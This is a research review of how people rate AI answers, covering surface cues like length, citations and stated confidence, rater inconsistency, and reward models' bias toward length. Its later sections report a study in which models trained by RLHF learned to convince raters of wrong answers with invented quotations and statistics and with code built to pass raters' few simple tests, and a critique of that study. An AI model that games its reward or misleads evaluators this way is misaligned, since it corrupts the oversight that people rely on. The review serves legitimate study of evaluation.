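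Seven of the twelve participants blamed their mistakes on explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relationship between expertise in a topic and missed errors. With so few participants, they could easily have failed to detect one.

The study shows that even people with the means to check an answer accept many wrong ones. It doesn't show that polished writing caused them to miss the errors, because people can't always tell what influenced them and the researchers didn't vary the style of the answers. Testing this would have required presenting the same wrong code with a clumsier explanation.

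### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length and stated confidence of explanations while keeping the answers the same. They used multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Participants saw the question and the model's response, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

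In the main experiment, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Some saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", while others also saw a short or a long explanation. The statement could instead begin with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, with different people seeing different versions, so long explanations can't seem more convincing here merely because they went with easier questions.

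Longer explanations made people more confident. Confidence was highest with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), lower with short ones (24 to 34 words), and lowest with the bare statement.

The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 57% with the bare statement and 54% with a long explanation, and their analysis favours the conclusion that there was no real difference between the two. The long explanation raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

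Few participants had the knowledge to judge the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, their final answers were correct about as often as the model's, and when they overruled the model they were right only a third of the time. For the trivia questions, they were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an explanation they can't check, a common situation when someone asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. Someone who knew some physics might have found a flaw in a long explanation of colliding carts that a one-line answer would not have shown.

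The wording of the confidence statement strongly affected how much people trusted an answer. They trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The experiment deliberately used wording that didn't always reflect how likely the answer was to be correct. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Trusting a confident tone therefore helps if the tone reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

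Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found a different pattern with a newer model, GPT-5. They gave 24 professionals 15 items based on the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. For each item, GPT-5 had written an analysis ending in a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers had reversed the conclusion in seven of these outputs and left the reasoning unchanged. Participants had to say whether each output was correct.

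| Length of output | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs caught | 95% interval for wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 17–49% |

People did no better than guessing on the short outputs, accepting about 75% of the wrong ones and 72% of the correct ones. They did much better on medium-length outputs, accepting 46% of the wrong ones and 81% of the correct ones. The planted errors contradicted the reasoning just above them, so a reader could in principle find them without outside knowledge, and some participants did notice a switch at the end.

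Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot" for critical thinking, but the data are too limited to support this. The intervals are wide, and the interval for medium-length answers overlaps with the other two.

A more serious problem is that each item had only one output, so length was tied to the item. The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds afterwards. With seven wrong outputs in three groups, each group probably had only two or three. If the medium-length outputs contained the most obvious contradictions, people would have caught more of them even if length had no effect. The statistical model allows for some items being harder than others, but with so few items it can't reliably separate their difficulty from the effect of length.

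The experiments' results also conflict less than they seem to. Friedman and colleagues' medium outputs overlap in length with Steyvers and colleagues' long explanations, so "long" doesn't mean the same thing in both studies. All of these texts are much shorter than the long leap-year answer, which has 400 words. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment is larger and much better controlled, and its results give no reason to think that a longer explanation helps people find errors.

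Newer models answer most ordinary questions correctly, so most of the answers that raters reject may be correct. Suppose only 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and raters perform as they did on the medium-length outputs in Friedman and colleagues' study. About 3% of the answers they accept would then be wrong. But 87% of the answers they reject would be correct, because they would reject almost a fifth of the correct answers, which far outnumber the wrong ones. Developers who use such ratings to look for a model's remaining errors would mostly find correct answers.

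### Citations

Many chatbots now search the web and cite the pages they find. Readers can use a citation to check a claim, but the citation can also act as a surface cue if they take the presence of a link as evidence that the claim is true.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025, using a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. The researchers ran the same kind of regression as style control, with added features for citations. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209), as did longer answers (0.334), though the coefficient for length was only 0.156 when people wanted to look up a simple fact.

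They then had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285, while irrelevant citations, to pages that neither supported nor contradicted the claim, had a coefficient of 0.273. If voters had opened the links and cared about what they found, the irrelevant citations should have helped much less.

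Miroyan and colleagues say that their analysis is correlational, and there are several other ways to explain the result. An answer with many citations may cover more of the topic, and voters may have liked it for that reason. A page that doesn't support a particular sentence can still be useful to the person who asked. Labeling errors may also explain part of the result. If the language model often confused supporting pages with irrelevant ones, the two coefficients would be similar even if voters treated the pages very differently.

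After the researchers adjusted for the number of citations, links to programming sites (0.073), community blogs (0.061) and social media such as TikTok (0.057) were associated with more votes, and links to Wikipedia with fewer (−0.071). This pattern would be odd if voters were just following a rule such as "trust reputable sources". The researchers read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question or out of date, as in an answer about sports news. Voters could have noticed that an answer was vague or old without opening any links.

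## When do raters check an AI answer?

Dual-route models of persuasion predict that people will scrutinise an answer less when scrutiny takes more ability or when they have less reason to bother. Drawing on economics, researchers who study how people work with AI systems similarly expect people to check if checking takes little effort or if being right matters a lot to them. Opening a cited page, for example, takes a few seconds, while testing code can mean installing the software it runs on.

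### Costs and benefits

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed this account to explain why people in a run of earlier experiments had accepted an AI's wrong suggestions at least as often when it gave its reasons as when it didn't. Other researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people had made a sensible choice, because the explanations saved them little work. Reading an AI's reasons for its answer about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

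They give no formula, but a simple version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile if

(c − t) × B > C

where c is the chance of being right after checking, t is the chance of being right by simply trusting the AI, B is what a correct verdict is worth, and C is the cost of the time and effort. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking would raise that to 95%. If a correct answer earns a bonus of 1 cent, checking brings in an extra 0.15 cents on average. If it earns 50 cents, checking brings in 7.5 cents. At $12 an hour, those amounts pay for about half a second of work and about 22 seconds.

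The researchers tested the account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them, usually with 80% accuracy. They measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In the first experiment, with 340 people, those who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong ones in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Drawing the AI's path on the maze let people follow it and see where it went through a wall, but this made no clear difference at either size. The drawn path did reduce overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the exit without help is hard.

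When people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead, they accepted more wrong suggestions. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, 114 people worked on the largest mazes and earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents.

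Vasconcelos and colleagues wrongly predicted that the drawn path would also help in the 25-by-25 mazes, and later suggested that these mazes weren't hard enough. Almost any result can fit a cost-benefit account if researchers infer the costs from the behaviour they want to explain. Their last experiment partly answers this objection, because it measured how much money an explanation was worth to 76 people. Participants valued an explanation more when it was easier to follow and when the maze was harder.

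Anyone who followed the drawn path through the maze could always see the AI's mistake. A longer chatbot explanation of the false leap-year rule would not expose the error unless it mentioned the year 2000. Otherwise, it would only give the rater more to read, which makes checking more work. This may be why long explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

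### Does paying for accuracy help?

Financial incentives also made people more careful with a real language model. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. They chose a model that nearly always got these details wrong. Each participant was asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

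In the first of these three experiments, with 812 people, the payments reduced requests for the model's advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. People without access to the model got 28% right without payments and 33% with them, so the payments made up for only part of the accuracy lost by having access to the model. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and payments still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. The payments must therefore have led people to discount some of the advice after seeing it, as well as to request less of it in the earlier experiments.

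But people can discount advice without checking it. Someone who can't remember the vehicle can only decide whether to trust the model. Because the advice was almost always wrong, distrusting all of it would have improved people's results as much as judging it carefully. Shaw and Nave (2026), whose work Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, did vary whether the AI was right. Their participants became less accurate and more confident when they consulted an AI that was wrong, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

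A bonus might do less for raters whose whole task is checking, since they may already be trying and a bonus can't give them skills they lack. Checking can also take a long time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowdworkers used the web to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. They averaged about 2.4 minutes per sentence and were right 75% of the time.

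At that rate, a rater would need an hour to check the 25 sentences in a 400-word answer, and she would misjudge about six of them. A bonus for a single vote is unlikely to be large enough to make this worthwhile.

*ChatBench* (2025) offers weaker evidence that small bonuses help. People answered questions alone or with a chatbot in two pilots, one with no bonus and one that paid 10 cents per correct answer. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. But the pilots were separate studies, and the researchers worried that a bonus could tempt people to look up the answers elsewhere.

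### Putting the evidence within reach

Raters can also scrutinise an answer more easily when someone has already found the relevant evidence. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) drew on the heuristic-systematic model to test this with 560 people. Each participant rated nine AI answers to general questions from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). Three answers were correct, three contained a minor error and three a major one. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run the search themselves.

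| Group | Correct answers | Minor error | Major error | Gap between correct and major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.97 |
| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 1.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 1.53 |

Both groups with search results separated correct answers from flawed ones more sharply. About nine in ten of the results contained the right answer, so people had little left to check once the results were on the screen. Displaying the results lowered the ratings of wrong answers and left the ratings of correct ones unchanged. The researchers had also considered that the mere presence of search results might make every answer more believable, which did not happen.

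In the Search Arena votes, by contrast, answers with citations to irrelevant pages won almost as often as answers with citations that supported their claims. The difference may arise because a displayed search result can contain the sentence that settles the question, while a reader has to open a link to find out whether the page does.

The finding fits one part of the dual-route prediction, that the quality of the content matters more to people who are better able to judge it. But the search results also gave these people new information, so they could catch an error by comparing two statements without thinking about the answer's reasoning. Nahar and colleagues didn't vary length, tone or formatting, so the experiment couldn't show whether such cues mattered less to the groups with evidence.

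Nahar and colleagues measured need for cognition, the trait of enjoying thinking. People with more of it gave lower ratings to answers with major errors (p = .016), but not detectably lower ratings to answers with minor ones. They suggest that motivation alone isn't enough when an error is subtle. This fits both dual-route models, but finding a significant effect for major errors and not for minor ones doesn't establish that the two effects differ. People who enjoy thinking were also more confident in all their ratings, including those on which they did no better than others.

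The maze experiments provide little evidence that need for cognition matters. In the hardest mazes, it did not detectably change how much explanations helped. Vasconcelos and colleagues found a relationship in the medium-sized mazes, but the analysis was exploratory and they hadn't predicted the result. Given the dispute over whether need for cognition affects how people respond to strong and weak arguments, it seems a poor basis for choosing raters.

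### Experts and crowdworkers

Expertise should matter more, because knowledge makes checking easier. Wu and Aji's comparison of crowdworkers and experts allows a rough test of this, since they planted errors and varied length. If experts give more weight to content and less to cues such as length, they should mark down errors more than crowdworkers do and short answers less.

Only the first half of the prediction came true. The experts penalized major errors about four times as heavily as the crowdworkers did, but they also penalized short answers slightly more heavily. This is consistent with the heuristic-systematic model, in which a cue can still influence people while they examine the content. A simpler explanation is that the experts had good reason to mark down an answer that said less. They may also have cared more about the task than the crowdworkers did, so we can't tell whether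 ability or motivation explains the difference between the two groups.

In a study by Kabir and colleagues, knowing the subject didn't clearly protect programmers from misjudging ChatGPT's answers, though only twelve took part. How much expertise helps depends on whether it covers the particular claim. A historian can spot a wrong date immediately but still need ten minutes to check a claim about tax law. Without time to check that claim, she may judge it little better than anyone else would.

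### Fatigue and dense tasks

Even careful raters might turn to surface cues as they tire. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report in *Plausibility as Failure* that evaluators relied more on these cues as tasks became denser over three rounds. The evaluators were three academics who judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Two analysts first judged the answers themselves, then looked for patterns in the evaluators' scores and comments. All five belonged to the research team, and the findings are largely qualitative.

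The first round had ten questions about real events, and the evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, depth and bias. The second had seven everyday problems, and the third had six questions designed to mislead, with a yes-or-no form for reporting errors. The evaluators tended to treat long answers and long reference lists as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant. They also mixed up the criteria, for example marking an answer down for correctness when their comment was about its depth.

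One question in the third round was about a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected. Their standards also varied widely. One evaluator gave a travel plan the lowest score for relevance because it had no actual train timetable, another gave it a middling score for a similar reason, and the third gave it the highest score without comment.

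These examples show that people with research training can judge answers by their length and references, but not that denser tasks or tiredness made them do so more. The questions, the forms and the number of prompts all changed from round to round, and some of the changes made the work lighter. Because of a mistake in preparing the materials, the team also left citations out of the first round's assessment, so the evaluators would have paid more attention to them in the second round whether or not they were tired. To isolate fatigue, the researchers would have had to give the same raters similar answers early and late in a session.

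Practice can also counteract fatigue. Jain and colleagues found that their crowdworkers got better at checking facts over successive rounds. By the end, assistance that had helped them at first no longer did, and some kinds made their verdicts worse.

### Trust in the system

Prior trust is t in the cost-benefit formula, the chance that the AI is right if nobody checks. A rater who thinks a model is right 80% of the time can improve her verdicts by at most 20 percentage points, even with perfect checking, and by at most 5 points if she thinks it is right 95% of the time. It makes sense for her to check a reliable model less, but she will then miss more of the errors it still makes. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of their experiments by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not revealing its accuracy, so they tested the other parts of the formula.

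*Confirmation bias* (2025) measured how far people moved towards a language model's guess after discussing a question with it. In log-odds, they moved about twice as far towards correct guesses as towards wrong ones. Someone who started out 50% confident in the model's guess would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. People evidently resisted wrong guesses somewhat, but on average the discussion still made them more confident in those guesses.

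After the discussion, people were right 71% of the time and the model alone 75%, so they would have done better to accept every guess. In the formula, c was lower than t, and their effort had a negative return. Someone who only wants correct answers could reasonably stop checking at that point, but a rater can't, because accepting everything would give the developer no information about which answers were wrong.

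### How stable are the verdicts?

Some researchers doubt that raters hold a settled view of the answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a technique called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some comparisons, they saw an answer labeled "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why they preferred it. In four trials per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

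Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". Explanations written after undetected swaps were about as long as explanations of genuine choices and took about as much time to write, so a developer could not have identified these swaps by timing the raters.

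The 9% figure probably understates what people noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this wasn't the answer they had chosen, and two language models classified the explanations. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, at the time or in a later questionnaire. Some explanations also described the merits of the original choice without mentioning a swap. The task also made detection difficult because the second page showed one answer with nothing to compare it to.

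The experiment shows that people can forget or fail to defend a choice they made moments earlier. They may still have read both answers carefully before choosing. Many of the pairs seem to have been close, since these participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A person who finds two answers about equally good can honestly give a reason for preferring either. The swaps also came after the vote, so the 91% figure does not estimate how many votes in ordinary preference data are wrong.

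Unstable votes could still tie a reward model's scores more closely to answer length, even if no rater gave length more weight. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on preference data after swapping some of the labels at random. With 30% of the labels swapped, the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable ratings in existing data instead of provoking them. They used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. In each dataset, they found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another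 rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

This inconsistency was systematic, so it would not average out over many raters as random inconsistency mostly would. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those who were less consistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

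Part of the 13-point gap could come from the scale. An annotator who scores every dangerous prompt close to 100 will look consistent because her scores have little room to differ. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%. The wider PluriHarms figure of 36% includes pairs of prompts that differed in harm. Among the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to mean the same thing, 17% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart.

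The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks, which is some evidence against carelessness as the explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues think many people had no real opinion to report, or made one up on the spot from whatever struck them first. But passing a check only shows that someone was reading at that moment, so these annotators may still not have considered every prompt thoroughly.

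Neither study shows that raters go by a particular cue, such as length. Wu didn't vary the style of the answers, and a rater who had weighed every claim could miss a swap as easily as one who had only noticed which answer was longer. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to exactly the same answer. This is slight evidence against a fixed rule of thumb, because a rater who always went by length would have given the answer the same score both times.

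### Direct tests of the dual-route models

To test the models' central prediction, an experiment must vary the quality of an answer, a surface cue, and the raters' motivation or ability. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, September 2026) partly does this. The researchers showed 285 Americans personal finance advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The advice had a label naming its true style, a label naming a false one, or no label. They used the Information Adoption Model, which is related to the elaboration likelihood model and separates the quality of an argument from the credibility of its source.

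Style most affected people's views of the message and its safety, while an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. People also preferred the planner's style when there was no label. The eight scenarios differed in how much was at stake and how easily someone could verify the advice, and these differences mostly affected judgments about risk and safety.

But the recommendation and its main reasons stayed the same in every style, so Kapadia and colleagues couldn't test whether high stakes made people more sensitive to good advice. The person facing those stakes was also a character in a story. A reader who learns that someone else might lose their savings may think the advice sounds riskier without feeling a need to examine it more closely.

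The table compares this experiment with others that meet part of the requirement.

| Study | Quality of the answer | Motivation or ability | Surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapadia and colleagues | Held constant | Varied within the story | Style and source label |
| Nahar and colleagues | No, minor or major errors | With or without search results | Not varied |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly always wrong | With or without payments | Not varied |
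| Steyvers and colleagues | Right or wrong | Not varied | Length and stated confidence |
| Wu and Aji | Planted errors | Crowdworkers and experts, not assigned at random | Length, spelling and grammar |

Wu and Aji come closest, but their two groups differed in more than expertise. None of the other studies varied all three. The central prediction, that raters rely less on cues and more on content as they become more motivated or able, is therefore still untested on people rating AI answers. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) proposes a related future experiment that would control whether people process a model's arguments by the central or the peripheral route. That experiment would measure persuasion, so it would not show what happens when people have to rate the answers.

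## Does training on ratings make answers convincing without making them accurate?

A rater who picks the worse answer because it is longer adds one misleading vote to a leaderboard. If a developer trains a model on many such votes, the model may start writing longer answers for everyone. This can happen only if the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and if adding length raises the score more easily than improving the content does.

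Even if a reward model favors length only slightly, a longer answer can score as well as a more accurate one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model adds 1 point for correcting a factual error and 0.2 points for every additional 100 words. Length hardly matters when two answers are about equally long. But a language model that can't correct the error can gain the same point by writing 500 more words.

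### How much of the reward is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one of Meta's small Llama models on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. Stack used upvotes from technical question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, a language model had written one answer under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions not to be, so no raters were involved.

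The researchers grouped answers from before and after reinforcement learning by length, in 20-token ranges. If training improved the content, the average reward should rise within each group. If training only made answers longer, the overall average should rise only because more answers fell into the longer groups, which already had higher rewards.

| Preference data | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
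|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When Singhal and colleagues raised the penalty for changing the model too much, the trained model's answers averaged only 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%, so length still explained most of the gain. Stack's higher share may be partly an artefact, since its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began.

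They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Automated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

Another comparison suggests that the judges' choices depended on more than length. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on the length formula did better with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the original model discouraged repetition, so the trained model reached the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the trained model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on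 RLCD.

The judges were language models used in place of people, and the researchers warn that these models may themselves favour length. The experiment therefore shows that, on this common test, the learned reward models offered little advantage over a crude formula, though people might have seen more of a difference.

### Do automated judges share people's tastes?

Developers sometimes use a language model instead of human raters because it is cheaper. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a GPT-4 verdict costs about 5 cents, compared with 75 cents for three minutes of a person's time.

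Researchers first had GPT-4 compare a smaller model's answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers turned to conversations that people had already compared for Anthropic. Those people also favoured longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one.

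Saito and colleagues measured the bias as a model's rate of disagreement with people when they chose the shorter answer, minus its rate when they chose the longer one. The difference was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. For example, if GPT-4 had disagreed with 20% of people's choices of the longer answer, it would have disagreed with about 53% of their choices of the shorter one.

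But a judge with no bias could also have a positive score. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and people choose correctly 80% of the time regardless of length. A perfect judge would disagree with 14% of their choices of the longer answer and 27% of their choices of the shorter one, because a vote for the shorter answer is more likely to be a mistake. That gives a score of 0.13. Some of GPT-4's apparent bias could therefore come from errors in the human votes.

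Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by changing one feature at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate their length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness, then rewrite each result without the exaggeration, so that both versions carried any other changes caused by rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference.

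The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. How they disagreed depended on the feature:

- For jargon and vagueness, the reward models went against the majority in more than half of the pairs, and they chose the exaggerated version far more often than people did.
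- For lists, the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too.
- For flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did. The commercial judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.
- For length, both kinds of model differed substantially from people, and the commercial judges showed some of their largest deviations.

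People and a reward model can choose flattery equally often but in different pairs. If each picked the flattering version half the time, independently of the other, they would disagree on about half the pairs. Some disagreement is also unavoidable because a different three people might have produced a different majority on a close pair.

To find the source of the reward models' biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the models' training data. When only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36 on average) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

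Annotators may have had good reason for their slight preference. In ordinary answers, jargon is a somewhat valid cue because it sometimes comes with technical knowledge, but the rewriting added jargon without adding knowledge. People could apparently distinguish the two cases, while a reward model that had learned to associate jargon with winning could not. Reinforcement learning creates the same situation if it makes a feature more common without changing the content.

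### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

A reward model that scores bad answers highly does limited harm if people can still recognise those answers as bad. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing people's judgements of a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. They expected approval to rise more than correctness.

The model for the question-answering task was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The model had to choose one and argue for it. One version learned from a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another learned from the reward model based on Arena votes.

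The programming task used a model of the same size, but there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model. Instead of using ratings, the researchers designed a reward that imitated how people check programs. Raters in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so a program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

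The raters had more skill and more reason to be careful than many who rate AI answers. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who knew Python and could write and run their own tests, judged the programs. The researchers had dismissed candidates who did badly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 for a question about a passage. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and none of them saw the same question twice.

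| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the reward model based on verdicts about arguments, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

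The error rate went up for 71% of raters in the first setup, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters can't explain the increase either. People also didn't try less hard. They used their full three minutes on the passages in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Part of the increase may come from how the researchers counted approval. Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and only the top two levels counted as approval. If a rater went from "not sure" to 75% confident in a wrong answer, that rating became a false positive. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75%, but on the passages, more raters were fully confident in wrong answers.

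### How did the wrong answers convince people?

When answering questions about the passages, the model invented evidence both before and after training. The earlier model's evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model made up plausible quotations and statistics. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's reasoning errors were harder to spot.

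On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes that raters usually look for. They were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate, named parts, so raters had to rely on their own tests. The programs tended to pass those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but every test the rater wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the rater wrote.

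This differs from winning votes with length or headings, because a quotation is evidence and a test is a real check. Like the invented statistics in the persuasion experiments, a false quotation can mislead even a rater who weighs it carefully. She could look for it in the passage, but at 250 words a minute she would read only about a fifth of the text, or 750 words, in the three minutes allowed. The programming model exploited the raters' habit of stopping after a few simple tests.

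Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the gold answers for the passages and all the official tests for the programs. These models became more accurate, and false positives increased much less. On the passages, raters often answered "not sure" because this reward ignored the quality of the argument. Whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers much more convincing therefore depends on what the reward can measure.

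A detector meant to catch such a model by examining its internal activity did little better than chance on the programs in this study. A similar detector had identified deliberately sabotaged code from another model almost perfectly.

### What could the reward models see?

The most serious criticism concerns how the researchers trained the model. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the code and found that the reward models for the passage task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could score how plausible an argument sounded, but they couldn't check it against the text.

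The language model had a similar problem, because during training it received only about the first tenth of a typical passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. With those passages, the model being trained could do little except guess and defend its guess well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

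The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics think the limit may have favoured dense code, which would partly explain why raters found the programs hard to read.

They then reran the setup that used Arena votes, with three main changes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study, so a model that has the facts can evidently earn this reward by answering correctly.

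The rerun doesn't show which change made the difference. When the critics kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say the problem had still disappeared, because they define it as accuracy falling while the reward rises. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text entirely caused the original result, since removing the text again didn't bring the problem back. The rerun is also weak evidence about whether people would have been fooled, because Wen and colleagues reported that accuracy stayed level while approval rose, and the critics had no human raters to measure approval. They didn't rerun the other two setups.

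The model trained with true correctness as the reward did become more accurate on the passages. If it also received shortened passages, the shortening can't have prevented learning, though it may have made learning much harder.

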